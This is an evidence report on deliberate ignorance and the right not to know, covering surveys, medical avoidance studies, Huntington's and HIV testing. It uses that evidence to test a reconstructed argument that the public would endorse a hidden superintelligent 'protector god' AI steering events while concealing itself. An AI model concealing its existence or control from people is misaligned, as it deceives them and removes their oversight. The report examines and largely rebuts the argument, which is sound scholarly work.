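# Preferring not to know: the evidence, the right not to know, and consent to a hidden guardian

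## What is the claim, and how is a preference for ignorance meant to support it?

Deliberate ignorance is choosing not to learn the answer to a question one knows of and cares about, even though getting the answer would take little or no money or effort. Psychologists and economists study how common it is and why people do it. Bioethics and law recognise a related right not to know, which lets people turn down information about their own health or genes. These are fairly modest matters, mostly to do with medical tests, but they might seem to support a much bigger claim. This report calls it the endorsement claim, and it holds that an informed public would approve if a powerful and benevolent guardian, such as a superintelligent AI, steered events for their benefit and hid its existence from them.

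A stock example of deliberate ignorance is James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. In *Having my own genome sequenced (Part 1)*, a video memoir recorded in 2008 and 2009, Watson recalls that the entrepreneur Jonathan Rothberg visited him around the autumn of 2004. Rothberg wanted his company, 454, to sequence Watson's genome before anyone else's. Watson agreed on the condition that the company could release everything except his gene for apolipoprotein E (APOE). One version of that gene, ApoE4, indicates a raised risk of Alzheimer's disease, and he did not want to know whether he was at risk. He reasoned that with two copies of ApoE4 he would probably have been ill already, but he worried about having one copy because his grandmother had had the disease. He says he stopped thinking about it after setting the condition.

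Scientists in Houston gave James Watson his finished genome sequence on a DVD in 2007, when he was 79. According to BioEd Online's *James Watson's genome sequenced*, they deliberately left out only the Alzheimer's gene, which he did not want to know about because the disease is incurable. He was happy to have the rest. If he carried a cystic fibrosis mutation, for instance, he could tell his son to get checked. When the scientists told him (wrongly, as it turned out) that he might have a dangerous mutation in the breast cancer gene BRCA1, his first thought was to warn his sister's daughters. So he welcomed actionable information, which lets its recipient do something to improve the outcome, and refused a result he could do nothing about. He also learned of mutations in three DNA repair genes, which did not much trouble him at 79, but he says he would not have liked to know about them at 20.

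According to MIT Technology Review's *James Watson's DNA Secrets Revealed or Not* (2007), Watson agreed quickly, told the press, and only then realised that he might not want the world to know about his disease genes. That is a wish for privacy, which a person can have while still being keen to read the result himself. Watson's own account and the BioEd Online report both say that he did not want to know, so he remains an example of someone who preferred ignorance, but the same redaction may also have served his wish for privacy.

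### What counts as deliberate ignorance

The definition of deliberate ignorance used here comes from *Cassandra's Regret*, a 2017 paper by the psychologists Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero that cites Watson's request. It requires that a person choose ignorance even when the information is free or nearly free, and that the question matter to them. Someone who never looks up the results of classic car auctions because he has no interest in cars is not deliberately ignorant of them. Watson meets both conditions because the company was reading his whole genome anyway and he cared about the answer enough to worry.

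Of the N questions that matter to a person, there are Ni whose answers the person does not know. The person does not want the answers to Ndi of those Ni questions. Deliberate ignorance exists whenever Ndi is greater than zero. The count includes only questions the person already has.

Nobody can decline the answer to a question that has never occurred to them, so Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero confine their definition to known unknowns, which are questions that one is aware of but cannot answer. This excludes unknown unknowns, which are questions that one does not know exist.

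Watson's case contains both a known unknown, his APOE status, and an unknown unknown, the fact that leaving out the gene would not hide that status. Nyholt, Yu and Visscher (2008), in *On Jim Watson's APOE status*, used his genome to show that genetic information is hard to conceal. Horton and Lucassen (2019), in *Consent and Autonomy in the Genomics Era*, explain that other people could infer his APOE status from linked markers elsewhere in the published sequence. Neither Watson nor the scientists realised this at the time, so he could not make a choice about it.

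The psychologists' second limit is that people must choose their own ignorance. If a physician does not tell a patient about a cancer diagnosis, the patient's ignorance is not deliberate, because the patient did not choose it. The psychologists also separate their subject from agnotology, the study of how outside parties produce public ignorance, which can persist against people's will. The standard example is the tobacco industry, which worked to keep people unaware of the evidence that smoking causes cancer.

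Much of the health research uses a wider term, information avoidance. *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance* (Offer, Oglanova and colleagues, 2025) defines it as any behaviour that aims to prevent or delay getting available but possibly unwanted information. This includes people who skip cancer screening, put off seeing a doctor or never return for an HIV result. Some of them may have reasons, such as the cost or trouble of a visit, that the stricter definition rules out. Even the wider term applies only to information that is available to the person who avoids it.

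### The hidden guardian

A hidden guardian is a powerful protector that steers events for people's benefit and conceals its existence from them. The clearest modern version is the "protector god", one of twelve possible futures with very advanced AI that the physicist Max Tegmark describes in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), a short guide to the twelve for the Future of Life Institute, describes the protector god as an essentially all-knowing and all-powerful AI that maximises human happiness. It intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of control over their own destiny, and it hides well enough that many people doubt it exists. In Tegmark's "benevolent dictator" scenario, by contrast, everybody knows that the AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people think this is a good thing.

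A defender of the protector god has to justify both its power and its secrecy, and a preference for ignorance could only help justify the secrecy. Someone might be content for an AI to run the world and still insist on being told about it.

One could also imagine a guardian more hidden than the protector god. People who doubt that the protector god exists have at least thought of the question, much as people who doubt the existence of God have, so for them it is a known unknown. A more hidden guardian would keep the question from ever coming up, which would make it an unknown unknown for everyone.

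Apparently nobody has argued in print that people's preference for ignorance justifies concealment on this scale. In *Superintelligence survey*, Tegmark (2017) offers his scenarios as futures for readers to choose among, each with positives and negatives, and Conn gives no argument of this kind for the protector god's hiding. The nearest published work is probably a paper by Aaron Hunter of the British Columbia Institute of Technology. He asks more broadly whether a computational agent is ever justified in preventing human users from accessing information, and how to make sure that machines do not keep secrets maliciously. The argument below is therefore a reconstruction, and a real defender might put it differently.

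### The argument in four steps

The argument needs two more ideas. One is the right not to know, a person's claim that others should not give them information about their own health or genes that they have declined. The 100,000 Genomes Project, which sequences the genomes of patients in England, offers an everyday example. As Horton and Lucassen describe it, participants can choose whether to receive "additional findings", which are results that matter for screening or treatment but are unrelated to the condition that brought the patient to the project. Other writers call these secondary findings. The project may change what it looks for over time, so a participant who declines these findings does not know everything they will include.

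The other idea is hypothetical consent, the agreement that people would give under stated conditions, such as full information. A surgeon who operates on an unconscious accident victim relies on something like this, because the surgeon has good reason to think that the patient would agree. Philosophers disagree about how much this kind of consent can justify. But a hidden guardian has little else to appeal to, because it cannot ask people whether they want to remain unaware of it without revealing itself.

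With those in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Many people choose ignorance about matters that are important to them.
2. Such choices deserve respect.
3. So an informed public would endorse a guardian's keeping them unaware of its existence.
4. That endorsement helps to justify the concealment.

The first step is a claim about how people behave, and evidence supports it. Offer and colleagues, for example, pooled studies from 25 countries and found that nearly one in three people avoided medical information or were likely to. The second step is a moral claim that is hard to dispute in cases like Watson's. It requires only that the company had no right to tell him what he had chosen not to know, whether or not that choice was wise.

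The argument depends mostly on the third step, which moves from what people do about their own test results to what they would say about the government of the world. At least two lines of reasoning could make that move look plausible. One starts from Watson's reason, which was that he did not want to hear about a disease nobody could cure. If the guardian is all-powerful, people who found out about it could do nothing about it either, and the news might take away the feeling of control that the guardian is trying to protect. The knowledge would be painful and useless, like the knowledge Watson turned down.

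The other way starts from pleasure. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero asked people to imagine watching a recording of a football match when a friend who knows the result walks in, and asked whether they would want to be told. Someone who says no can enjoy the suspense because the friend keeps quiet. A defender of the guardian could say that human history is a bit like the match, because people strive harder and care more about how things turn out if nobody has told them that a protector will step in before anything goes too badly wrong. If the public understood this, the defender says, they would ask the guardian to keep quiet too.

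The fourth step is only that endorsement *helps* to justify the concealment. The guardian might still be wrong to hide for some other reason, or wrong to hold so much power.

### The rival reading

One can accept only the first two steps and conclude that the evidence supports each person's choice about their own information and nothing more. Watson's request gave the company a reason to withhold his APOE result from him, but it gave nobody a reason to withhold anything else from him, or anything from other people.

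Those who read the evidence this way can point to the two limits in the definition. Watson knew the result existed and decided for himself not to see it. A person living under a hidden guardian has made no such decision, and may never have thought of the question. One person can also decline a test result without preventing another from learning theirs. BioEd Online reported that, at about the time Watson held back one gene, the geneticist J. Craig Venter told *Nature* he had put his own genome sequence in a public database. It is harder to see how a guardian could reveal itself to people like Venter and stay hidden from people like Watson, since those who knew would tell others.

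A defender of the third step could reply that the line around a person's "own" information is not sharp even in genetics. Relatives share genes, so one person's result can tell another something they never asked to know, as Watson's worry about his nieces shows. The defender could add that people don't always need to know exactly what they are declining. Participants in the 100,000 Genomes Project can refuse a whole category of findings, and Horton and Lucassen compare choices like this to "broad consent", in which people agree to the general principles behind a decision without knowing the details. Perhaps a public could say, in similarly general terms, that it would rather not hear some truths about its situation. But Horton and Lucassen add that broad consent can work only inside trustworthy institutions with measures to prevent abuse. Participants in the project at least know that the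 institution exists, and they can withdraw if they are unhappy with how it treats their data.

On the rival reading, someone could refuse every genetic test, ask friends never to give away a football score, and still want to know who is running the world. This is compatible with people like Watson being common and their wishes being reasonable.

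## How often do people say they would rather not know?

Most of the evidence on how many people prefer ignorance comes from asking them. The highest figures come from Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero, who had a polling company interview 1,016 adults in Germany and 1,002 in Spain, face to face in their homes. The company filled quotas so that each sample matched its country in age, gender, region and size of settlement. Interviewers asked people whether they would want to know ten things. Five concerned death and divorce. The psychologists called the other five positive, mostly because finding out early could spoil a surprise. The table gives the share of people who said no.

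| Would you want to know... | Germany | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| when your partner will die? | 89.5% | 90.5% |
| what your partner will die of? | 90.4% | 88.9% |
| when you will die? | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| what you will die of? | 87.3% | 84.0% |
| whether your new marriage will end in divorce? | 86.5% | 85.8% |
| how a football match you are watching on tape ended? | 76.9% | 70.4% |
| what you are getting for Christmas? | 59.6% | 69.2% |
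| whether there is life after death? | 56.9% | 44.6% |
| whether the sapphire you bought abroad is genuine? | 48.6% | 54.3% |
| the sex of your child before birth? | 40.3% | 34.7% |

Only 4.2% of Germans said they would want to know when they will die, and another 8.2% were unsure. People were more divided about the positive events. The paper's abstract says 40% to 70% would rather not know about these, although the figure for the football question was 77% in Germany.

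Only 1.1% of Germans and 0.6% of Spaniards wanted to know the answer to all ten questions. Declining a single answer, even a football score, was enough to exclude a person from this group. The psychologists also picked events that seemed likely to produce deliberate ignorance, and left out events such as next week's lottery numbers, where knowing seems to have only advantages. They warn that nobody knows how to draw a representative sample of the questions that matter in a life, so their results are an "existence proof" for these ten events only. The sapphire question fits their own definition of deliberate ignorance rather loosely, because testing the stone costs 50 euros and the buyer can't return it, so some people may have refused just to save the money.

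The question about life after death is the closest to the hidden guardian case, because it concerns how the world is arranged rather than the respondent's own body or marriage. A defender of the endorsement claim could cite the roughly half of respondents who would not want to know the answer, but about half would want to know. Across the two countries, 54% of those who had attended no religious service in the past month did not want to know, compared with 36% of those who had attended four or more. Attendance is a crude measure of belief, but the people who take a higher power most seriously also seem to be the most eager to find out.

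The interviews also covered paternity, and Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero published those answers separately in 2024. In both countries, only about 4% of fathers said they had ordered a DNA test to check that a child was theirs. Among men without children, 38% in Germany and 33% in Spain said they would order one if they had a child. The psychologists conclude that 96% of fathers do not want to know. Some of them probably don't, but others may not have ordered a test because they had no doubts. Respondents estimated that around 10% of fathers in Germany and 20% in Spain were wrong in believing a child was theirs, but a man can believe that about fathers in general and still feel sure about his own children.

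### Medical information

For health, the broadest evidence is the meta-analysis by Offer and colleagues, which pools 92 studies and six survey datasets with 564,497 participants. The pooled rate of avoidance is 30.3% (95% confidence interval 26.5% to 34.1%). Nearly two-thirds of the participants come from a single American study of HIV, so the total is a poor measure of how widely researchers have studied avoidance. That study does not distort the average much, because the method limits the weight of any one very large study. About half of the studies come from the United States, few come from Africa or South America, and none come from the Middle East.

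The 30% combines people who had avoided information, doctors or tests with people who only said they were likely to. Because Offer and colleagues use the wider term, the figure may also include some people who were put off by cost or inconvenience. Hicks et al. (2024), in *Information avoidance*, define the term more broadly still, as practices that moderate a person's interaction with information, for instance by making it less intense. They add that writers often use the word to blame people, although avoidance often benefits the people who do it.

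The rates differ by disease:

| Disease | Share avoiding | 95% confidence interval | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.3% | 12.8%–35.7% | Chronic but manageable |
| Cancer | 29.1% | 23.3%–34.8% | Often treatable |
| HIV | 31.7% | 24.6%–38.9% | Treatable, not curable |
| Huntington's disease | 40.4% | 26.0%–54.8% | Incurable |
| Alzheimer's disease | 41.3% | 1.8%–80.7% | Incurable |

So avoidance falls as treatability rises, as one would expect if Watson's reasoning is common. This pattern is not well established. The Alzheimer's figure comes from three studies with 251 participants in total, and its interval is wide enough to contain every other rate in the table. The intervals for diabetes and Huntington's disease also overlap. The diseases differ in other ways too, such as how far they run in families and how much stigma they carry. Offer and colleagues expect people's views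 of curability to matter, but they leave the reasons for the differences to future research.

The pattern matters for the endorsement claim because one defence of the guardian's secrecy is that people could do nothing about an all-powerful protector anyway. Being unable to act on information seems to make some people prefer not to have it, and news of the guardian would be an extreme case of such information. But most people in these studies did not avoid information even about the two incurable diseases (although a much smaller share of people at high risk actually take the Huntington's test).

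#### Who avoids, and how far they trust

Offer and colleagues also reported how avoidance correlates with other factors, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. The strongest correlation was with perceived stigma (0.36), though only three studies measured it. People avoided information more if they felt overloaded with it (0.26). They avoided it less if they felt able to manage their own health (−0.28) or trusted doctors, medical information and the medical system (−0.25). Gender, race and, surprisingly, how threatened people felt by the disease were unrelated to avoidance. The correlations are modest, since 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation between people, and they don't show what causes what.

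People who avoid medical information trust the medical system less than others do, which is a problem for anyone defending the hidden guardian. If they avoided information because they were content to leave things to the experts, we would expect them to trust the system more. A patient who avoids information because she distrusts her doctors has given no sign that she would like a more powerful authority to look after her in secret. The correlation between avoidance and trust was −0.73 in Africa and −0.20 in North America, but the African figure matches the most extreme result in the whole set, so it probably comes from a single study.

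Someone who skips an HIV test because of stigma, fearing that the neighbours might hear of it, may be quite willing to learn the result. They may only want privacy, as Watson perhaps partly did.

Money also explains part of the avoidance. People with health insurance avoided information slightly less than people without it (−0.13). But the Max Planck Society's *One in three people avoid information about their own health* (2025) notes that cost can't explain all of it, because German insurers often pay for check-ups and tell their members about them, and many people still stay away. The researchers could not use the data to compare Germany directly with other countries or to work out whether avoidance made anyone's health worse.

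### Everyday information that might hurt

*Measuring Information Preferences* (Ho, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2020) introduces the Information Preferences Scale, a 13-item questionnaire about choices people are more likely to face than whether to learn the date of their death. Most items describe a situation in which the news could be good or bad and could be useful. For example, you gave a toast at your best friend's wedding, and you overhear people discussing the toasts. Do you want to know what they really thought of yours? People answer on a four-point scale from "definitely don't want to know" to "definitely want to know", and the two negative answers count as avoidance.

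In the first study, 380 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, chose not to know 32% of the time on average. The rates ran from 21% for the price of some theatre tickets to 51% for how much money they would have had in a retirement fund they had turned down. Ho and colleagues also asked a version of Watson's question: if a genetic testing service was already tracing your ancestors, would you want it to tell you, at no extra cost, whether you had a raised risk of Alzheimer's? Only about one in five declined, as Watson did, and that share barely changed across three studies with more than 2,300 people in total.

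Two items come closer to the case of the hidden guardian than anything about genes or money. In the first, people agree or disagree with the statement that, if others know bad things about their life that they don't know themselves, they would prefer not to be told. Here somebody else already holds the information, and the person can't foresee what it is. Between 32% and 38% preferred not to be told, depending on the study. In the second, from a separate set about work, people are told that artificial intelligence is likely to cause job losses in many occupations, then asked whether they would like to know if automation puts their own job at risk in the next ten years. Only about 14% would rather not know, the lowest rate of any item in either set. People can act on a threat to their job by retraining, whereas they may be unable to do anything about an all-powerful guardian. Still, neither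 result suggests that most people want others to keep large facts about their situation from them.

#### Does avoiding one thing mean avoiding another?

The third step of the argument for the endorsement claim applies a preference about one subject to a very different subject. This step would be easier to accept if people generally preferred not to know, whatever the subject.

People who prefer not to know in one area of life are more likely than average to prefer it in others, but there are plenty of exceptions. When 499 people filled in Ho and colleagues' scale of information preferences twice, four weeks apart, their two scores correlated at 0.64, so the scale measures something reasonably lasting. Ho and colleagues also estimated how closely preferences in the scale's three areas are related, after allowing for noise in the individual answers. The correlation was 0.39 between finance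 and health, 0.48 between finance and personal characteristics (such as how attractive others find you), and 0.54 between personal characteristics and health. Scientific American's *Why Do People Avoid Facts That Could Help Them?* adds that even people who were fairly open to information often had at least one area where they preferred to stay uninformed.

In the German survey, answers correlated strongly only when the questions were closely related. Wanting to know when one would die correlated at 0.83 with wanting to know the cause. The five questions about negative events also followed a rough order. People who wanted just one answer usually picked divorce, and people who wanted to know the date of their partner's death usually wanted the other four answers too. Among the positive events, the average correlation was only 0.14. Not wanting to know the date of one's own death correlated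 at only 0.16 with not wanting to know whether there is an afterlife, so there is little reason to expect it to predict much about people's answers on a hidden guardian.

In *The non-unitary nature of information preference*, Liew, Embrey and Newell (2023) compared several personality-style questionnaires, including the Information Preferences Scale, with people's choices in a task where they could ask for information. They found very little relationship between the two. "Information preference" may therefore be a name for several loosely connected habits.

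#### Do the answers predict what people do?

Ho and colleagues got somewhat better results in their largest study, which surveyed 1,459 people twice, two weeks apart. One survey contained the scale, and both ended with an offer to send people to a website with real and possibly unwelcome information. The topics included pay gaps between men and women, retirement income, local effects of climate change, the person's risk of burnout, and what an algorithm would conclude about their character from a photograph. Some people could instead check facts that might embarrass their own political party.

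A person who scored one point higher on the four-point scale was about 12 percentage points more likely to accept the offer. The link held when people had filled in the scale two weeks before the choice. It also held for work, politics and the environment, which the scale does not cover, but not for retirement income, which is close to the topics of its finance items. The scale therefore has some predictive value, but it is a weak guide to any one decision.

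Most people declined to visit the websites. Between 37% and 87% refused, depending on the topic and the round, compared with the 32% who avoided information on paper. These refusals can't all be counted as deliberate ignorance. The participants were earning small sums for short tasks, and visiting a website takes unpaid time. Many may not have cared what an algorithm would infer from their photograph. Choices with more at stake, such as whether to take a test for a fatal disease, are a better check on whether people mean what they say.

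Ho and colleagues also tried an older questionnaire that uses general statements, such as "I would rather not know" followed by a topic. On its own, it did not predict which websites people chose to see. This suggests that people's general opinions about not knowing are a poor guide to whether they want a specific piece of information when it is offered. A poll asking people in general terms whether they would rather not know about a hidden guardian would probably have the same weakness.

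### Why the figures run from a quarter to nine in ten

These studies can seem contradictory. Nearly nine in ten Germans would not want to know when they will die, but fewer than one in three patients and survey respondents avoid medical information, and about one in four avoid information about diabetes.

Certainty probably explains part of the gap. The Information Preferences Scale asks whether people would want a doctor to estimate their life expectancy from their answers at a check-up. Between 21% and 44% did not want the estimate, whereas 88% of Germans did not want to know when they will die. People can hope an estimate is wrong or treat it as a reason to exercise more, but a date that is certain to be right leaves much less room for either. No real test gives that kind of foreknowledge, so the highest figures in this literature are for a choice that nobody has faced.

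The two questions differ in other ways, though. One went to representative samples in face-to-face interviews and the other to online workers, and only the scale mentions a doctor. Even with identical wording, the share declining the life expectancy estimate fell from 44% in the first study to 37% in the second and 21% in the third. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a drop that large in samples of this size. Anyone who quotes a single percentage for "people who would rather not know" should probably allow for variation of that size.

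Wording also affects the results. In early versions of their questionnaire, Ho and colleagues told people to expect either good or bad news, and more people avoided the news when they expected it to be bad. The final version doesn't tell people which to expect. It always asks whether they want the information, because asking whether they want to avoid it might suggest avoidance to them. It also offers no "unsure" option. The German questions on death did offer one, and the psychologists counted only firm refusals as avoidance, so their figure may be slightly lower than if everyone had been forced to choose.

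The studies also differ in whom they asked. About a quarter of those in the medical meta-analysis looked at people at high risk, such as patients' relatives, for whom the question is urgent. Others used students, who may never have thought about it. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero note that earlier studies of medical testing usually found refusal rates of 10% to 30%, well below their own. They deliberately left out tests for HIV, Huntington's disease and similar conditions because they wanted to see whether deliberate ignorance extends beyond severe illness. It does, at least for the events they chose. But their nine in ten and the meta-analysis's one in three come from different questions, so averaging them would make no sense.

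### People also look for useless and unpleasant information

The opposite preference, for finding out, is also well documented. *The Pandora Effect* (2016), by the behavioural scientists Christopher Hsee and Bowen Ruan, describes an experiment in which people waiting for a study to start could pass the time by clicking pens, some of which gave a painful electric shock. People clicked more pens when they didn't know which ones would shock them than when the pens were labelled. Finding out had no benefit except to satisfy their curiosity.

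In *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2021) found that people were more inclined to get information when it seemed important, even if it could not help them make any decision, and when something had recently drawn their attention to the gap in their knowledge. *Subjective functions* (2025) suggests that seeking and avoiding information could have the same source, with people avoiding information when their expectations are too optimistic and seeking it when they are too pessimistic. Humans may not be the only animals that seek useless information. The same paper describes pigeons that preferred an option with a random outcome to one that gave them twice as much food.

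These findings weaken the idea that people will leave a painful and useless fact alone, but they don't cancel the evidence for deliberate ignorance. A shock from a pen is over in a moment, whereas someone who learns the date of his death has to live with it, so people could be reckless about the first and careful about the second. The finding about attention is a particular problem for the endorsement claim, because asking people whether they would like to stay unaware of a guardian draws their attention to the possibility that one exists. Golman and colleagues also found that people want information more when they expect it to be good news. If the guardian is benevolent, news of it is good in at least one respect, so people might be eager to hear it.

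## Do these preferences hold when the choice is real?

The endorsement claim is about what people would say, so it matters whether their answers match what they do when they can have the information. The longest record of such choices comes from Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder that gradually damages movement, thinking and behaviour. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50, and there is no cure. Each child of someone with the mutation has a 50% chance of inheriting it, and almost everyone who inherits it will develop the disease if they live long enough.

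Since 1993, healthy adults have been able to take a direct DNA test to learn whether they carry the mutation that causes Huntington's disease. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, found that people without symptoms rarely take it, although it costs little and predicts the disease almost perfectly. They also cite earlier research in which people were noticeably more interested in genetic tests when the question was hypothetical. So for serious genetic diseases, surveys probably overstate how eager people are to know.

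### How many people take the Huntington's test

The most complete figures come from the United Kingdom. In *22 years of predictive testing for Huntington's disease* (2016), Baig, Strong and colleagues collected records from all 23 centres there that offer the test. They estimate that 17.4% of adults at 50% risk took it between 1994 and 2014.

Nobody keeps a list of everyone at risk in Britain, so the researchers had to estimate how many people could have taken the test. They multiplied the share of adults who have the disease, which they put at 12.3 per 100,000, by 4.2, because an Australian study had found about 4.2 people at 50% risk for every patient. They then added the people who became eligible during the study. Uptake is T/D × 100, where T is the number of tests taken by adults at 50% risk and D is everyone at 50% risk at some point in the period. T was about 8,400, so D must have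 been about 48,000. Many earlier studies left the newly eligible people out of D, which made uptake look higher than it was.

Estimated uptake depends on how common the disease is, and two British studies had given very different figures for its prevalence. Baig and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with other plausible values and got estimates from about 14% to 27%. Studies in Northern Ireland and the Australian state of Victoria used the same method and got about 15%. A Slovenian study reported 44.7%, but it counted only at-risk people whom doctors had already identified, so it probably missed many who had never come forward.

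In Britain, demand for the test fell even as people got used to it. Centres carried out an average of 535 tests a year on adults at 50% risk from 1994 to 1998, and 362 a year from 1999 to 2014. Some of the early demand may have come from people who had been waiting for a direct test. A 2024 clinical primer, *Huntington's disease*, still puts the share of at-risk people who ask for the test at under 20%, and attributes this mainly to the lack of a treatment that changes the course of the disease.

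Not all of the other 80% or so have chosen ignorance. Baig and colleagues note that some people don't know that a relative has the disease, so they don't know they are at risk. Others would have to travel, miss work, or go through several counselling sessions to be tested. The result can also have financial consequences. According to the primer, British insurers may ask for it when someone applies for more than £500,000 of cover.

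Oster and colleagues studied a group that avoids some of these problems. The Prospective Huntington At Risk Observational Study (PHAROS) enrolled 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who had a close relative with Huntington's disease and had not taken the test. They had to know about their risk to join, so the result was a known unknown for all of them. Over about ten years, roughly 7% took the test, and about 5% took it before they had any signs of the disease. Oster and colleagues say the study's rate is close to the rate among at-risk people in general, even though it admitted only people who had not yet taken the test.

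Money probably doesn't explain much of this. The laboratory charged $200 to $300, and counselling might have doubled the bill, but that is not much for a result that could change the rest of someone's life. Like Watson, the participants also agreed to let researchers analyse the gene without telling them the result, which the terms kept from everyone else too.

### How untested people plan their lives

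Examiners in PHAROS checked participants about every nine months for early signs of the disease, such as involuntary movements, and rated how likely each person was to have it. They did not pass these ratings on. The participants separately gave their own estimate, from 0 to 100, of the chance that they carried the mutation.

The participants underestimated their chance of carrying the mutation. Those with few signs of the disease put it at about 40% on average, when it was about 50%. As the signs got worse, the true chance rose towards 100%, but the average estimate rose only to a little over 50%. Among untested people with unmistakable signs, 11% said they had no chance of carrying the mutation.

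A wish to avoid bad news may not explain all of the optimism. *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, a response to this research, calls its evidence compelling, but the response's title suggests that the disease itself may stop people noticing their symptoms. Oster and colleagues considered the similar possibility that the disease had confused people. They reply that people with quite mild signs, who were unlikely to be confused, also failed to adjust their estimates, and that confusion would not explain why the errors were nearly always optimistic.

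Untested people also made decisions as if they were healthy. Oster and colleagues compared them with people who knew they carried the mutation and people who knew they didn't. In any given year, those who knew they had it were more than twice as likely to retire as those who knew they didn't. They were also more likely to make a major financial change or to change how they spent their free time. Untested people behaved like those who knew they were free of the mutation, rather than falling between the two groups as they would have if they had been planning for both possibilities. Those with more than a 90% chance of carrying it retired somewhat more often, but otherwise mostly behaved like other untested people. The comparison isn't perfect, because people who take the test may differ in other ways from people who don't.

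Watson's reason for refusing, that he could do nothing about the result, does not fit these refusals well. People at risk of Huntington's can't prevent the disease, but they can decide how to spend their healthy years, and those who know their result seem to decide differently. So the people who refused the test probably gave up information many of them would have used, and some presumably kept working and saving for a retirement they would be too ill to enjoy.

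The preference for ignorance appears quite strong here, but it often doesn't last. People were more likely to take the test after new symptoms appeared. Of the PHAROS participants who acknowledged symptoms, 30% had taken it. In another study, COHORT, the figure was 75% among people who noticed symptoms before being tested. Oster and colleagues estimate that as many as half of all people at risk will eventually take the test to confirm what they have already concluded from their symptoms.

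### Small payments for HIV results in Malawi

The Huntington's studies observed choices without trying to change them. *The Demand for, and Impact of, Learning HIV Status* (Thornton, 2008) describes an experiment that shows how much persuasion people need to learn their HIV status. In 2004, nurses offered free HIV tests at home to people in about 120 villages in rural Malawi. The test required only a mouth swab, and about 91% accepted. The results were ready two to four months later, and people had to collect them in person from a tent about two kilometres away on average.

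After taking the sample, the nurse asked each person to draw a token from a bag. The token determined the value of a voucher, which ranged from nothing to three dollars and averaged about a day's wage. People could cash the voucher only after hearing their result.

Of those who drew nothing, 34% came for their results. Offering any money raised attendance by 43 percentage points. Even the smallest payments, worth about a tenth of a day's wage, doubled attendance, and each extra dollar added about 9 percentage points.

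The experiment shows that inferring a preference from behaviour alone can be misleading. Most people would learn their result in return for a very small sum, so they can't have had a strong wish to avoid it. Yet without the payments, two-thirds would have failed to collect a free result about a deadly disease, and an observer might have concluded that most villagers did not want to know. Many of those who stayed away had probably just not found the time, as the results came out during the planting season in two of the three districts. People who lived more than 1.5 kilometres from the tent were also slightly less likely to come.

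Thornton mentions another possible explanation. Going to the tent might suggest to the neighbours that a person had been having unsafe sex, and a voucher gave people a respectable excuse to go. If so, the money overcame embarrassment as well as inconvenience.

Other evidence also suggests that convenience matters a great deal. Thornton notes that only about 65% of people returned for their results at African clinics that required a second visit, but nearly everyone stayed to hear them when clinics used rapid tests. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Demand for and Impact of Learning HIV Status in Malawi* reports that rapid testing at home increased take-up more than the payments did. A lack of basic facts can also keep people away. *Statistics and Stories* (Adam, 2025) describes an experiment in which more university students in Ghana went for an HIV test after learning how common new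 infections were and where to get tested nearby.

Some people in Malawi may have had a firmer wish not to know. Oster and colleagues read Thornton's results as showing that about 20% stayed away even though they would have been paid to come. People with HIV were about 5.5 percentage points less likely to collect their results than people without it, though chance could explain a difference of that size. In one district the gap was 11 points. None of these people had heard their results, but some may have stayed away because they suspected they had HIV. Others may have been too ill to travel.

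The information was also less useful in Malawi in 2004 than it would be somewhere with good medical care, because few people could get drugs to slow the disease. Two months after the results came out, interviewers offered people cheap condoms. Sexually active people with HIV were three times as likely to buy some if they had learned their result, but on average they bought only two more than those who had not. People who learned that they did not have HIV bought no more than before. A positive result did lead people to protect their partners, but the effect was small.

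### Giving up money to avoid a herpes test

Someone who avoids a test may only want to avoid the needle or the trip to the clinic. Ganguly and Tasoff (2016), in *Fantasy and Dread*, designed an experiment to rule these reasons out. Their participants were 194 young adults, mostly students, who learned about the two types of herpes simplex virus. Nearly all thought type 2 (HSV-2) was worse than type 1 (HSV-1). WGBH's *Why we think ignorance is bliss even when it hurts our health* (2014) explains that everyone had to give blood, whatever they chose. If participants declined the test, the researchers had their blood poured down the sink while they watched. Those who took the test would get their results in confidence.

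Participants had to give up $10 to avoid a test in some of the choices and to have one in others.

| | HSV-1 | HSV-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up $10 to avoid the test | 6.7% | 11.9% |
| Gave up $10 to have the test | 22.7% | 25.3% |

Few participants gave up money to avoid the tests, but those who did are about as clear a case of deliberate ignorance as an experiment can produce. At least twice as many gave up money to find out. Most participants did neither, so any preference they had was worth less than $10 to them.

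More people avoided the test for HSV-2, the worse virus, even though participants thought on average that they had only a 10% chance of having it, compared with 34% for HSV-1. So people seem to avoid news more when it could be worse. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the abstract of *Fantasy and Dread* reports that people were three times more likely to avoid the HSV-2 test, but the ratio in the full sample is less than two. The larger ratio apparently comes from the 96 people who made these choices before doing anything else in the experiment. Their answers may be better evidence because no earlier task could have influenced them, but only about five of these people (5%) avoided the HSV-1 test.

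The same participants also made choices about good news. They chose when to open an envelope that might contain a prize, and knowing sooner could not help them make any decision. When the prize was $10, 36% gave up 50 cents to put off finding out, and 18% gave up 50 cents to find out at once. When the prize was $100, more people paid to find out at once (43%) than to wait (25%).

The people who paid to wait seem to have valued the suspense, which gives some support to the football-match defence of the guardian's secrecy. But fewer people wanted suspense when they had more to hope for, and the existence of an all-powerful protector would presumably matter more to them than $100.

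### Results that people can act on

If people mainly dislike useless bad news, more of them should accept a test when they can do something about the result. Oster and colleagues summarise earlier studies of people with a family history of disease. About 60% took genetic tests for breast and ovarian cancer and about 40% took them for colon cancer, compared with fewer than 10% for Huntington's. For Alzheimer's, only 25% of the people researchers contacted were interested in a test.

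This fits the pattern in the surveys, but the comparison is rough because the studies recruited people in different ways, and being interested in a test isn't the same as taking one. Being able to act on the result can't be the whole explanation either. Doctors can screen for colon cancer and often treat it, but fewer than half of the people in those studies took the test.

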